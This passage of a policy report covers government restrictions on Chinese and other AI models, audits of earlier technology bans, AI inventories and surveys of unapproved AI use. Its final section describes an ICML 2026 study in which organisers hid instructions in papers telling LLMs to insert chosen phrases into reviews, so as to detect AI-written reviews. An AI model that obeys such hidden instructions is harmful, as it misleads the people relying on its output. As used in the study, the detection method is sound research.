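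None of this has much effect on Qwen itself. The listing was designed for companies that sell their products, but Alibaba gives Qwen away. A firm that downloads the model signs no contract with Alibaba and pays it nothing, and the Pentagon's ban on awarding contracts to listed companies exempts components.

In September 2026 the NSA, CISA and FBI issued a joint advisory accusing six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba, of "industrial-scale" distillation of American models, The Next Web reported that month in *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The advisory is a warning and does not ban the use of the companies' models. Its accusation concerns how the models were made, so it gives users little information about whether running them is dangerous.

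GSA's rules could have more effect than the Pentagon's lists because civilian agencies buy heavily through GSA contracts. Its draft contract clause of March 2026 would have banned foreign AI systems and "any AI components manufactured, developed, or controlled by non-US entities", as quoted by Jenner & Block. That would have excluded French and British models as well as Chinese ones. In June GSA replaced the ban with a duty to "maximize use" of American AI, according to Crowell & Moring's *GSA Issues Proposed AI Contract Clause, Seeks Feedback*. It opened the new version to formal comment on 17 June. The final rule would probably apply across GSA's governmentwide contracts, with suspension or termination as possible penalties, according to Holland & Knight (2026).

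The revised clause may still exclude open-weight models by accident. It would require contractors to pass duties on to whoever supplies their model. Nvidia, the AI chipmaker, told GSA that the publisher of an open model often has no dealings with the government and could not carry out those duties (Will, 2026, *Revised GSA AI clause hasn’t fully calmed industry concerns, comments show*). American open models would then be shut out on the same ground as Chinese ones. Palantir, which sells a platform that runs other companies' models, objected that it would have to answer for models it doesn't control. It asked GSA to withdraw the rule and argued that the agency has no independent power to make a governmentwide one.

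### One contractor and three clients

Suppose a company answers public enquiries for a US federal agency, the state of Virginia and an Australian federal department. It wants to use one model for all three, fine-tuned from Qwen and run on the company's own servers under its own product name.

The federal rules on using Qwen depend on the agency. At the Pentagon, section 1532 does not cover Qwen unless the Secretary issues guidance, and the ban on contracts with Chinese military companies applies to Alibaba, which makes Qwen, but not to a firm that downloaded the model. Civilian agencies that buy through GSA would be affected if GSA adopted its draft clause, which PilieroMazza says covers contracts in which a language model processes government data. The contractor would then have to show why it had not used an American model, and might also need commitments that Alibaba has no reason to give.

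Virginia's February 2025 order named DeepSeek and covered state devices and networks. It does not stop the contractor from running Qwen on its own servers, although the state's contract might. Australia's February direction did not cover Qwen either, but the contractor would need to check whether officials have added Qwen to the federal Deny List and whether the department's contract treats the contractor's servers as government systems.

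If the company had started from a DeepSeek model, the answers would diverge.

| Client | Fine-tuned from Qwen | Fine-tuned from DeepSeek |
|---|---|---|
| The Pentagon | Allowed unless the Secretary issues guidance | Probably banned without a waiver |
| Civilian US agency | No governmentwide ban; GSA clause pending | No governmentwide ban, but an agency such as NASA has its own |
| Virginia | Outside the 2025 order | Probably outside it, if officials never use DeepSeek's app |
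| Australian federal department | Allowed unless on the Deny List | Probably banned on government systems; less clear on the contractor's |

The Pentagon entry is marked "probably" because the contractor could argue that it, not DeepSeek, developed the fine-tuned version. This argument is weak because fine-tuning usually keeps most of what the original developer trained, and Congress banned the use of DeepSeek's AI, which the contractor would still be using. But no court has ruled on it, and the argument gets stronger the more the company changes the model.

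A company that wants one product for everyone has to satisfy its strictest client, so the Pentagon's rule would in effect protect Virginia too. This works as an all-must-permit rule, though no government designed it. A company can avoid it by running a separate model for each client, which costs much less with software than with telephone equipment. It could then lawfully use DeepSeek for Virginia but not for the Pentagon, without evading the Pentagon's rule.

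The clients might never learn which model they had. Anysphere, the American company that makes the coding tool Cursor, built its flagship Composer 2 model on a base model from Moonshot, and this became public only when an independent developer identified the base model, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026). The contractor in the example may face the same problem while building its product. If its programmers use Cursor, a Chinese model has helped write the code, even if the product runs on an American model. Section 1532 would not forbid this for Moonshot, but it would if Cursor had chosen DeepSeek and the code were for the Pentagon.

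### The House report and the case for Chinese models

The Cursor example comes from a report of 20 November 2026 by two Republicans, Andrew Garbarino, who chairs the House Homeland Security Committee, and John Moolenaar, who chairs the Select Committee on China (House Homeland Security Committee, 2026). Their committees had spent seven months looking at how Airbnb, DoorDash and Anysphere use Chinese models. The two chairmen compared the models to equipment from Huawei and ZTE, which Congress later paid $5 billion to remove from American networks. They added that a model is harder to trace than a radio on a tower, because anyone can rename it and pass it on inside another product.

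The companies had ordinary business reasons for using Chinese models. Airbnb runs fine-tuned Qwen models on US servers. One powers an assistant that handles about 80,000 exchanges a day, and another summarises roughly 250,000 support cases and calls. DoorDash had deployed 25 Chinese model families, each with running costs of at least $5,000. Neither company had paid a Chinese developer. The chairs found that companies adopt these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and good, according to Smalley's *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke* (2026). The chairs had acknowledged much the same in a July letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026).

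The other advantage is isolation. The committees accepted that running a model in the United States substantially reduces the risk of sending user data to China, and an organisation can go further by running it on a network with no outside connection. It cannot do this with a service such as Claude or ChatGPT when the developer keeps the weights. A Chinese military project also specified an offline network, with models from four Chinese companies, as IANS reported from the committees' findings. In a July 2026 letter defending open-weight models in general, more than 230 companies, including Microsoft, Meta, Google and OpenAI, wrote that relying only on closed models "is not inherently safe", since such models can fail in ways that outsiders cannot detect, as Will reported.

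The chairs' best reply is that isolating a model protects data but does not stop the model's output from misleading its users. In the letter that opened the inquiry, which the House Homeland Security Committee published in April, they pointed to a 2023 Chinese regulation on what AI services may generate. An assistant that rebooks holidays will seldom touch on subjects that Beijing censors, but a model that summarises news for an embassy might. The chairs also warned that Chinese models may behave differently in ways that ordinary evaluations miss, which is hard to answer because no test can prove that a hidden behaviour is absent. The same concern applies to any model whose training the user cannot inspect, including American ones, so the argument depends on whether Chinese developers have more reason, or face more pressure, to plant hidden behaviour.

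Dependence also worried them, though their evidence is mixed. DoorDash said it would need six months to replace one Chinese model in a larger system, but could drop most of the others almost immediately. Some developers' new licences also require large commercial users to negotiate separate terms. A company can keep running the copy it has, so tighter terms on later versions would leave it with an ageing model rather than a sudden loss of service. In June, American customers of Fable 5 had less protection against such a loss.

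Rules about official devices cannot reduce the fastest-growing danger, which is the use of open-weight models in cyberattacks. According to the chairs, an American developer reported in September that Zhipu's newest open-weight model could build complete cyber exploits on its own, at a level comparable to Mythos Preview. The National Institute of Standards and Technology, which houses CAISI, identified it as the most cyber-capable open-weight model so far. The chairs also described break-ins at several of South Korea's largest banks and other financial institutions in late September and early October. Public reports said that the attacker had used a Chinese hacking tool powered by a DeepSeek model. In 2025, South Korean ministries had blocked DeepSeek on their own computers and the country's regulator had suspended the app, but neither these steps nor stricter bans on use by officials could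 have affected an attacker with a downloaded copy.

The committees did not find that the three companies had broken any rule, at least in the parts of the report covered by Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026). None of the restrictions in the table applies to an American company's ordinary private business, so the use of Chinese AI that the chairs documented is not leakage, however widespread it is. The chairs want to change the law so that some of this use would count as leakage.

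### Proposals for one federal rule

The chairs' 12 recommendations would keep Chinese-developed models out of federal contract work and sensitive functions in critical infrastructure. They would also create an "AI bill of materials", a list of the models inside a product and where they came from, and fund American open-weight models, which would address the reason companies gave for using Chinese ones.

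The No Adversarial AI Act, introduced in June 2025, would require the Federal Acquisition Security Council, an interagency body that deals with supply-chain risks, to publish and update a list of AI from foreign adversaries. Federal agencies could not use anything on the list, according to Akin's *U.S. Lawmakers Introduce No Adversarial AI Act* (2025). MeriTalk reports that exceptions would need approval from both Congress and OMB. If so, exemptions would be much harder to get than under section 1532, where the Secretary of Defense decides alone. The bill has sponsors from both parties in both chambers.

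The bill does not appear to have become law by December 2026. A selective tracker by Steptoe (2026), last updated on 3 August, listed only one enacted AI law, on an unrelated subject, and in November Moolenaar, who introduced the House bill, was still asking for a ban in federal contract work. Even if the bill passed, it would bind only federal agencies, so Virginia and Australia could still allow the models it banned. The list would also need a rule for derivatives, because a ban on Moonshot's models that did not mention products built on them would have missed Composer 2.

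### Whether stricter places use the models less

Nobody appears to have measured this. The chairs reported that much of the use of Chinese models in the United States is hard to track. Spending is a poor measure of use because the models are free to download. Download counts do not show where a copy runs or how many times it has been copied again.

Data on use of the app probably exist, because government networks normally log which websites their users contact. Agencies could count weekly connections to DeepSeek before and after each order. Of the bodies in the table, NASA and Commerce offer a fairly clean comparison. NASA banned DeepSeek at the end of January 2025, and Commerce bureaus were sending out their notices in March, so for several weeks NASA employees were under a ban and Commerce employees may not have been. Suppose, hypothetically, that connections fell by 90 percent at NASA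 in that period and by 70 percent at Commerce, because the novelty had worn off everywhere. A study of NASA alone would attribute the whole 90 percent to the ban, although most of that fall would have happened anyway.

Even this comparison has weaknesses. Commerce may have blocked the site before it told its staff, and agencies that ban early may have staff who were already cautious. The logs would also not include use on personal phones, which South Australia's ruling does not cover. According to the Department of Home Affairs, Australian federal bodies assess their own security every year and report the results, but a report that a ban is in place does not show whether staff obey it.

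To track use of the weights, investigators would need records that private companies hold. Cloud providers may know which published models their customers run, at least when customers choose them from the provider's own menu. A count by country and type of customer would show whether use of Qwen grew more slowly where governments had been strict, or whether people who lost the DeepSeek app moved to hosted copies. An AI bill of materials would help with contractors if suppliers knew which models their products contained and reported them honestly. Investigators would have to check a sample of products themselves, as the developer who identified the model inside Composer 2 did.

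## Audits of earlier technology bans and of AI inventories

Auditors have checked for older banned technology, but they do not appear to have checked which AI models are inside the products that governments buy. Most large US agencies have an inspector general, an internal watchdog who can read contracts, test devices and publish the results. The Government Accountability Office (GAO) does similar work across the government. Their reports cover what agencies have installed, listed or bought, so they show more reliably than ban announcements whether banned technology still gets through.

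### Banned equipment in the government's own catalogue

Section 889, the 2018 law against Huawei equipment, also covers ZTE, Hytera, Hikvision and Dahua, along with their subsidiaries and affiliates. Agencies had to stop buying the companies' telecoms and video surveillance equipment in August 2019. A separate law banned products from Kaspersky, a Russian antivirus company, starting in October 2018.

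Much of the enforcement fell to GSA, whose purchasing schedule offers nearly 64 million products and services. *Multiple Award Schedule Contracts Offered Prohibited Items, Putting Customers at Risk* (2023), a report by GSA's inspector general, found that the agency relied mainly on contractors' certifications that they sold nothing banned and on a keyword search of the online catalogue, which staff ran about once a quarter. Over nine rounds, the search turned up 32 banned items on 23 contracts, although all 23 contractors had certified that they sold none.

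When the search found a banned item, staff hid it from the online catalogue. The contractor then had to delete it from its own price list, which agencies could also buy from, but nobody at GSA checked that it did. The auditors examined 34 contracts and found four that still listed banned items. One contractor kept 21 types of banned antivirus software on its list until March 2023, though GSA had issued three contract changes to remove them, the first in December 2020. Another contractor took 140 days to complete a removal that was due within 30. GSA, which knows of more than 400 affiliates, did not begin looking for their products until February 2022.

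The auditors also found that 10 of the 32 items GSA had hidden were on sale again under slightly different part numbers, which the search tool treated as new products. A GSA official first agreed that all 10 were banned, then said that only two still contained banned software, so the number of real violations may be small.

The auditors included 23 of the 34 contracts because GSA had already caught them, and chose the other 11 because something about them looked suspicious, so four out of 34 does not show how often banned items get through on contracts generally. The figure also counts contracts that listed banned items, whether or not anyone bought them. GSA knew of at least one agency that had bought a banned item, but it did not track buyers.

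GSA alone ran the catalogue and could cancel contracts, so divided authority does not explain these failures. It seldom used that power. Its guidance suggested sending a letter of concern for each offence and refusing to renew the contract only on the fourth. One senior official told the auditors that compliance was solely the contractor's responsibility. GSA could drop Anthropic in one evening in February 2026 because it had only one supplier to remove, whereas section 889 required it to find products from hundreds of companies among many resellers' listings.

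### TikTok at the tax agency

Congress banned TikTok from government devices in December 2022. On 27 February 2023 OMB gave agencies 30 days to find the app, remove it, block its website and set up a process for exemptions. The Treasury's inspector general for tax administration (TIGTA) checked how the Internal Revenue Service (IRS) had followed these instructions and tested devices at three offices.

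The IRS had blocked TikTok on many of its devices before the law existed. Managers said it had always blocked TikTok on its computers, and in October 2022 it blocked the site on 6,300 mobile devices. But according to TIGTA's *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (2023), the agency's Criminal Investigation unit had more than 2,800 mobile devices that could still open TikTok's website. About 900 of the unit's staff could also reach the site from their computers. By August 2023, more than four months after the deadline, the unit had neither blocked TikTok nor asked the Treasury for an exemption.

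This unit manages its devices separately from the rest of the IRS and uses a different vendor. The law, the deadline and the parent agency were the same for everyone, so the difference between the unit and the rest of the agency is some of the best audit evidence that divided authority weakens a ban. But the investigators also had more reason than most staff to want TikTok, and they might well have obtained the exemption the law allows for law enforcement if they had asked. IRS managers rejected TIGTA's recommendation to block the 2,800 devices, and the IRS commissioner later told Bloomberg Law that the exemption process had "not yet been resolved".

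The IRS also disagreed with OMB about the personal phones that about 770 people used for work. IRS managers held that the ban did not cover these phones. OMB told the auditors that it did, but when TIGTA met the managers in August, they had still not asked OMB. The managers argued that they could not control what staff did on their own phones without violating constitutional rights. They eventually agreed to settle the question with OMB by October 2024, 19 months after the original deadline. TIGTA's second report, *The Internal Revenue Service Is Not Fully Complying* (July 2024), found that the agency was also still not meeting the rules on contracts, which it should have met by June 2023.

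TIGTA measured whether devices could reach TikTok, not whether anyone used it. Access is the right measure if the ban is meant to remove an opportunity for spying, but it is weak evidence of how many staff ignored the rule.

### Warnings without a ban

The Pentagon had no ban to enforce when its inspector general examined purchases of commercial electronics. DoD OIG's *Audit of the DoD's Management of the Cybersecurity Risks* (2019) mainly covered purchases made with government purchase cards, which staff usually use for items under $10,000. Army and Air Force cardholders had spent at least $32.8 million on products with known security risks, according to *DoD Spent Millions on Off-the-Shelf Tech With Known Security Risks* (2019). Roll Call (2019) listed more than 8,000 Lexmark printers, 117 GoPro cameras and 1,573 Lenovo products among the purchases.

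Government bodies had been warning about Lenovo computers since 2006, but the Pentagon had not banned them, FedScoop noted. The auditors found that the department had no controls to stop risky purchases and no strategy for managing the risk. Its list of approved products included some risky ones, according to MeriTalk.

Each cardholder could in effect approve a purchase alone, even if another agency had issued a warning, which is close to an any-may-permit rule. No restriction existed, so these purchases were not leakage and there was no removal time to measure. Federal agencies are in a similar position with Qwen, which officials have warned about but not banned governmentwide.

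### What agencies know about their own AI

Enforcing a ban on a model depends on an inventory of AI use. Since December 2020, a presidential order, later backed by a law, has required most agencies to list their AI "use cases" (the particular jobs they use AI for). GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2023) examined these lists at 23 civilian agencies. Twenty of them had reported about 1,200 uses in total, but only five of those 20 had given complete information.

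Many of the errors were basic. Agencies gave no stage of development for 346 entries, and nine agencies included research projects that the rules excluded. GAO found that the State Department had listed 15 systems that it later decided were not AI. GAO told all 15 agencies with faulty lists to correct them, but many had not done so by mid-2024. Meanwhile, GAO reported that the number of listed uses at 11 agencies rose from 571 in 2023 to 1,110 in 2024.

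Reports from 2026 show that the problem has continued. The Small Business Administration (SBA) published its first AI inventory only in March of that year, according to GAO's May report, *Artificial Intelligence* (2026). SBA officials could not explain why there had been none before, because they lacked records and the responsible staff had changed.

The IRS had 126 active AI uses on its list in June 2025. GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a March report on the IRS, found at least one fault in 62 entries. It also found that the list left out several tools used by Criminal Investigation, the same unit whose devices could still open TikTok. Officials there said they might have excluded some tools to avoid revealing law enforcement information. The list also left out the AI that a contractor, ID.me, used to verify taxpayers' identities. The IRS officials in charge of that contract said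 they had not known ID.me was using AI.

USDA OIG's *Cybersecurity of Artificial Intelligence Technology at USDA* (2026) found that 73 of the 82 operational AI uses listed by the Department of Agriculture had started without the required security authorisation. The auditors could not verify the list because it depended entirely on staff reporting their own uses in response to an annual request. They warned that poor inventories lead to staff using AI tools that their organisation has not approved (shadow AI). The 73 uses are evidence only of skipped checks, since they were on the department's own list. The auditors did not measure hidden use.

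Staff can also use an approved tool for a job that nobody has reviewed. According to Nextgov's *VA's AI chatbots not designated high-impact, despite clinical use, watchdog says* (2026), clinicians at the Department of Veterans Affairs used two approved chatbots for patient documentation. The department had not classed the chatbots as high-impact, which would have triggered extra safeguards.

Less is public about the Pentagon, which GAO noted is exempt from the inventory requirement for civilian agencies. The Pentagon has its own inventory, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* (2022) found that it left out classified work. GAO also recommended that the Pentagon define what each of its parts is responsible for in AI. In August 2026, officials expected to finish this by April 2027, months after the 180-day deadline for removing Claude.

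### Why a model is harder to find than a modem

Even a complete list of AI use cases might not help much in enforcing a ban on one model, because it records what the AI is used for. The IRS lets one entry cover several models, and its documentation includes the type of model, which might not identify the developer or version. Agencies may also leave some common commercial products out of their public lists.

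Kaspersky's software often came preinstalled on computers that agencies bought in bulk, much as AI models come built into other vendors' products. A scan could find Kaspersky's files, but a model on a supplier's server leaves nothing on the agency's machines. Searching contracts may not reveal the model either. IRS procurement officials told GAO that a search for "AI" can miss it because their contracts describe the results they want, not the technology. They still had thousands of contract documents to examine.

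A supplier can also replace the model behind a chatbot overnight, under the same product name and contract, which it cannot do with a modem an agency already owns. After its audit, the Department of Agriculture promised a checklist for every technology purchase and a process to review authorised systems when AI is added to them. Neither would necessarily catch a supplier swapping one model for another in a system already known to use AI. GSA's search tool failed to match products when a few characters in a part number changed, and a fine-tuned model sold under a new name would be even harder to match.

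Unlike GSA, which did not know who had bought banned equipment, the supplier of a hosted model usually knows who its customers are. The billing records of the developer and cloud firms may therefore be the best inventory for a model such as Claude, though not for an open-weight one.

### What auditors blame

| Subject | Causes that auditors named | Was divided authority one of them? |
|---|---|---|
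| Banned items in GSA's catalogue | Reliance on contractors' word, a weak search tool, slow follow-up | No |
| TikTok at the IRS | A separately run unit that neither blocked the site nor sought an exemption; outdated policy on personal phones | Partly, within one agency |
| Pentagon electronics | No purchasing controls and no strategy | No |
| Civilian AI inventories, 2023 | Staff errors and different readings of the instructions | No |
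| Small Business Administration inventory | Missing records and staff turnover | No |
| IRS inventory | Staff cuts, unclear guidance, unsearched contracts | Only for duplicated projects |
| Agriculture's AI | Speed put ahead of security; self-reporting | No |
| Veterans Affairs chatbots | No formal way to track risks; "an informal collaboration" between two officials | Partly |
| Pentagon AI inventory | No overall plan; undefined responsibilities | Partly |

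Auditors blamed poor records, weak checks and unclear instructions more often than divided authority. In three of the nine reviews, they identified divided authority within a single department as part of a control problem. In none did they blame a conflict between departments, courts or statutes. GAO criticised "fragmented" oversight at the IRS, but for causing waste, as five business units had at least six AI tools for reading paper tax forms. GAO attributed the entries missing from the IRS's AI inventory to unclear guidance and to contracts that nobody had searched for AI.

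This count probably understates the effect of division between agencies. Congress put inspectors general inside individual agencies, as Erickson (2024) explained in testimony for GSA's inspector general, and their recommendations go to that agency's managers, so an inspector general at the Treasury is poorly placed to conclude that OMB is at fault. Some causes that look like poor management may also come from divided authority. IRS procurement officials had not updated their rules on contractors' AI because they were waiting for guidance from the Treasury, which had to apply guidance from OMB. GAO described this as a gap in guidance, but it was also a delay caused by three bodies acting in sequence.

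Auditors also tend to look where they expect problems, as GSA's auditors did when they chose which contracts to review. This is less of a concern with GAO's 2023 review, which covered nearly every large civilian agency, so its finding that 15 of 20 inventories were faulty does suggest a general problem. However, that review did not examine a ban, and few offices have a reason to audit a ban that seems to be working.

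### The Kaspersky order

The first stage of the Kaspersky removal came closest to a successful ban under divided authority. On 13 September 2017 the Department of Homeland Security ordered civilian agencies to remove the company's products (CISA, *BOD 17-01*). Agencies had 30 days to scan their systems, 60 to plan the removal and 90 to begin it, according to Nextgov's *DHS finds Kaspersky software at 15 percent of agencies* (2017).

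Two months later Jeanette Manfra, a senior Homeland Security official, told a House subcommittee that 94 percent of agencies had met the first deadline (96 of 102, according to i360Gov). About 15 percent had found the software. Defense Daily reported that the six late agencies were "very small" and that the department was helping them to scan. As the weakest-link theory predicts, they had missed the deadline because they lacked capacity, not because they disagreed with the order. Since they were small, the share of government computers left unscanned was probably well below 6 percent.

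The order had advantages that a ban on an AI model may lack. Homeland Security could bind every civilian agency, the product was easy to detect, and most agencies did not have it. The agencies that had it had often acquired it unknowingly, so few officials had a reason to defend it. By contrast, agencies had chosen Claude, and some wanted it back.

Manfra's figure also covered scanning and reporting, not removal, although i360Gov's wording suggests that the 96 agencies had already removed the software. No auditor appears to have checked later whether all 102 agencies removed it. The banned antivirus software that GSA's contractor was still listing in March 2023 was probably Kaspersky's, since the other five companies named in the two laws mainly make telecoms and surveillance equipment. The US government later barred Kaspersky from selling antivirus and cybersecurity products to anyone in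 the country. That ban has no exceptions, unlike the 2017 order, and it applies to the seller, so it does not depend on each agency searching its own computers.

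## Surveys and natural experiments on people using AI that is not allowed

Auditors can search an agency's devices and contracts for a banned product, but they usually cannot see what staff do with personal accounts on their own phones. Researchers call this behaviour shadow IT and were studying it before chatbots existed. Acken and colleagues, cited in *It's not approved, but many, like myself, ignore the rule* (2025), defined shadow IT as software, hardware and services "acquired without the knowledge of the IT department". Shadow AI is the same practice with AI tools.

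Staff who use unauthorised AI are mostly trying to get their work done. In one corporate study, Silic and colleagues found that staff widely used unauthorised applications that made them more productive or helped them work together, and that distrust of the IT department encouraged this. Often there is no approved AI tool. KPMG (2025) found that only 22 percent of Canadian public sector organisations had adopted AI, while half of the public servants who used it at work relied on publicly available tools.

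If people use banned AI mainly because they lack approved tools, fewer staff should break a ban on one model when they have a good substitute. Federal agencies that dropped Claude in early 2026 could turn to other American models, so there should have been little secret use of Claude there until Anthropic released Mythos, which had no close rival.

### What the surveys asked

Few surveys of unapproved AI use cover public employees. Thomson Reuters, which sells information and software to professionals, reported results for government staff separately in its 2026 survey. *Investigating Shadow IT Use and Adoption in Educational Institutions* (2026) covers American schools and universities. The University of Melbourne and KPMG ran the largest general study, and *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) summarises its results.

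Three commercial surveys of workers in general give higher figures. MarketingProfs described one by Cybernews, Lee described one by the software company PagerDuty, and HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows* described an online panel from May 2026.

| Survey | Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Government professionals | Using AI tools their organisation has not sanctioned | About 27% |
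| Thomson Reuters, 2026 | Professionals in all industries | The same | 34% |
| American educators, 2026 | 110 who knew their institution's policy | Using unapproved technology against the policy | 20% (22 people) |
| University of Melbourne and KPMG, 2025 | About 48,000 people worldwide | Using AI in ways that contravene their employer's policies | 44% |
| Cybernews, August 2025 | 1,003 employed US adults | Using AI tools for work that their employer has not approved | 59% |
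| PagerDuty, June 2026 | Office workers | Using AI tools not allowed for work | 66% |
| Online panel, May 2026 | 1,020 employees | Using AI tools they found themselves | 76% |

Companies that sell security or AI products benefit from high figures for unauthorized AI use, and their choice of whom to survey can raise those figures. IBM, for example, surveyed only full-time office workers who were already familiar with AI tools, according to the method note in its *Is rising AI adoption across the US workforce creating shadow AI risks?*. Headlines can also exaggerate the results. The headline on Lee's article gave PagerDuty's result as 72 percent, but that was the share at companies with at least 1,500 employees.

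Survey percentages also depend on which workers are counted. In 2024 Microsoft and LinkedIn reported that 78 percent of AI users brought their own AI tools to work. Because 75 percent of the knowledge workers surveyed used AI, about 59 percent of all those surveyed brought their own tools.

The lower government figure is plausible, partly because fewer government staff use AI at all. Gallup found that 43 percent of US public sector employees used AI at least a few times a year in late 2025, according to Smart Cities Dive. PagerDuty's 66 percent is higher than that, so it cannot apply to government offices unless use there rose very fast. But a Google-sponsored survey of 3,335 public servants in ten countries, published by ITIF (2026), put total use above 70 percent.

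None of these surveys asked about a named model. An official who uses a personal ChatGPT account without permission counts as a shadow AI user but does not breach a ban on DeepSeek.

### Unapproved, forbidden and unreported

Much of the use in the table may not break any rule. In the Cybernews survey, 57 percent said their direct manager knew about their unapproved tools and supported them. Some staff use AI without choosing to, because software companies build it into ordinary programs. Forrester's *Small Purchases, Big Risks* points out that government workers may not realise that a grammar checker can send data to an outside service.

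Staff often don't know the rule either. Only about 30 percent of the American educators knew that their institution had a policy on unapproved technology. Of the administrators asked about the policy, three said it strictly prohibited such technology, 13 said they decided case by case, and the rest were unsure. One administrator described the policies as "regularly ignored and rarely enforced". In *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a small study of a software organisation, 41 of 65 respondents were not aware of any AI policy and another 18 were unclear on the details. The study did not establish that the organisation had a policy, so there may have been none to know about.

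An explicit ban is easier to understand than other AI policies. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026) tested how freelancers interpreted clients' AI policies and found that their readings varied widely under nearly every policy except outright prohibition. But workers who read restrictive policies, including "No AI", often thought they could use more AI than the client intended. Some of this error is unavoidable, because workers can only misread a total ban as allowing too much.

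These problems inflate the figures, but people also hide their AI use, which lowers them. In the Melbourne study, 61 percent of employees had avoided revealing when they used AI. He and Bu (2025), in *Academic Journals' AI Policies Fail to Curb the Surge*, found that only 76 of about 75,000 scientific papers published since 2023 disclosed help from AI. For early 2025, they estimated that the share of AI-written content was about 40 times the share of papers that disclosed AI help.

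That ratio somewhat overstates the secrecy, because not every journal required disclosure and a few collected it in a cover letter or submission form, which readers never see. He and Bu also found that AI-assisted writing grew equally fast in journals with and without a policy. This is weak evidence about bans, since only 27 of the 5,114 journals prohibited AI and most asked authors only to declare it.

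### Italy's block on ChatGPT in 2023

A sudden ban lets researchers study whether people break rules without having to ask them. On 1 April 2023 Italy's data protection authority blocked ChatGPT over privacy concerns and lifted the block about four weeks later. One national body made the decision, and it applied to the whole country at once. The ChatGPT of that time is long out of date, so studies of the ban are now mainly useful for showing how people respond to losing a tool.

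In *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*, Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) compared software developers in Italy with developers in Austria and France on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They used difference-in-differences, a method that here subtracts the change in Austria and France from the change in Italy over the same days. Among developers who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a software release fell by about half for two working days, then recovered.

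Kreitmeir and Raschky (2024) later reached a different result in *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI*, which replaced their first paper. They studied more than 36,000 developers, added Spain to the comparison and covered four working days before and after the block. They found no significant overall change in output, apart from a small fall in the number of developers closing reported problems. Developers with newer accounts produced slightly more without ChatGPT.

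Both versions also include evidence that Italians looked for ways around the block. On the first working day, searches about tools that disguise a user's location rose 52 points on Google's scaled index, then fell back over the next three days. The index does not show how many people searched or whether they got around the block. Use of one anonymity tool rose about 9 percent over the week, though use of its standard version did not clearly change.

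*Beyond Code* (Bonabi, Bana and colleagues, 2025) studied the same block over a longer period, tracking the activity of 88,022 developers in Italy, France and Portugal for eight weeks before the block, four weeks during it and four weeks after. Productivity in Italy fell by 6.4 percent during the block, and by 15 percent among the newest quarter of users. The second figure conflicts with Kreitmeir and Raschky's finding that inexperienced developers did better. The two teams defined inexperience differently, and the four working days that Kreitmeir and Raschky studied may be too few to show how losing a tool affects projects that take weeks.

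The 6.4 percent fall in output suggests that the block stopped some people from using ChatGPT, but it doesn't show how many, because nobody knows how much output would have fallen if everyone had lost access. If it would have fallen by 10 percent, people kept about 36 percent of the benefit despite the block, whereas if it would have fallen by only 6.4 percent, they kept none.

Bonabi and colleagues argued that circumvention barely affected their result, since they got similar estimates from the first week alone, when they expected few people to have found a way around the restriction. Kreitmeir and Raschky's search data weaken that argument, because searches for circumvention tools peaked on the first working day. Other AI tools also stayed available. Bonabi and colleagues found no sign that developers switched to GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant, but some may have switched to other tools.

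The Italian and South Korean measures against DeepSeek in early 2025 would suit the same method, but no published study appears to have used them to measure whether people kept using the model.

### Scientists in countries without ChatGPT

OpenAI does not offer ChatGPT in China, Russia, Iran and several other countries. Bao, Sun and Teplitskiy (2024), in *Where there's a will there's a way*, tested whether scientists there used it anyway. They took abstracts written before ChatGPT existed, asked ChatGPT to polish them, and trained a classifier to tell the two versions apart. Then they applied the classifier to several years of preprints, which are papers posted online before a journal accepts them.

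By August 2023 the classifier flagged about 22 percent of preprints from China as written with ChatGPT's help, compared with 11 percent from countries with legal access. With controls for subject and month, use over the whole period was 7.9 percentage points higher without legal access in biology and medicine, and 2.2 points higher in a second group that was mostly computing, mathematics and physics.

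Scientists who don't normally write in English have more reason to want AI help, so use in China might have been even higher without the restrictions. To account for this, Bao and colleagues compared only Asian countries where English is not an official language. Use was still 2.2 points higher in the restricted countries. They concluded that geographic restrictions had been ineffective in science.

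The evidence is weaker for the period when ChatGPT was the only major chatbot, from 30 November 2022 to 5 February 2023. The study found no significant difference between countries with and without access, but there was very little use to restrict. Even before ChatGPT existed, the classifier mistakenly attributed about 2 percent of biomedical preprints to it, and its estimates for those first months were hardly higher. By the time the gap between the two groups of countries became large, other chatbots were available. Baidu gave invited users access to Ernie Bot from March 2023, though it opened the chatbot to the Chinese public only after August 2023. The study also measured only the polishing of abstracts, so it may miss scientists with legal access who mainly used ChatGPT for other tasks.

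In China's case, OpenAI blocked the service from outside, and the Chinese government told its technology companies not to offer it. Both wanted the same result, so conflicting rules cannot explain why people still used it.

Unofficial sellers offer AI models in countries where those models are restricted. *Real Money, Fake Models* (2026) describes a substantial market and reports that some sellers misrepresent the model they supply. A survey of their customers could therefore count people as users of a restricted model they never used.

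### A randomised ban at a scientific conference

The closest recent study to a controlled test of a ban is *Use and Effects of LLMs in Peer Review* (Kim, Deng and colleagues, 2026). It covers ICML 2026, a machine learning conference whose reviewers judge one another's papers. The organisers set two rules on large language models (LLMs), the kind of AI behind chatbots. One rule banned reviewers from using LLMs at all. The other let them use LLMs to understand a paper or polish their own writing, but not to judge the paper or draft the review. Kim, Deng and colleagues randomly assigned one of these rules to each of 1,920 reviewers who had said they would accept either.

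The study estimated AI use in three ways. The organisers hid instructions in the papers, telling LLMs to insert two chosen phrases into their answers, then searched the reviews for those phrases. Kim and colleagues ran a sample of reviews through Pangram, a commercial classifier of AI-written text, and later sent reviewers an anonymous survey.

| Measure | Under the ban | Under the limited-use rule | Difference |
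|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers who told the survey they had used an LLM | 22.5% | 91.5% | Down by three quarters |
| Reviews containing the hidden phrases | 1.5% | 2.9% | Down by about half |
| Reviews the classifier did not rate as fully human-written, randomised reviewers only | 51.8% | 64.6% | Down by a fifth |

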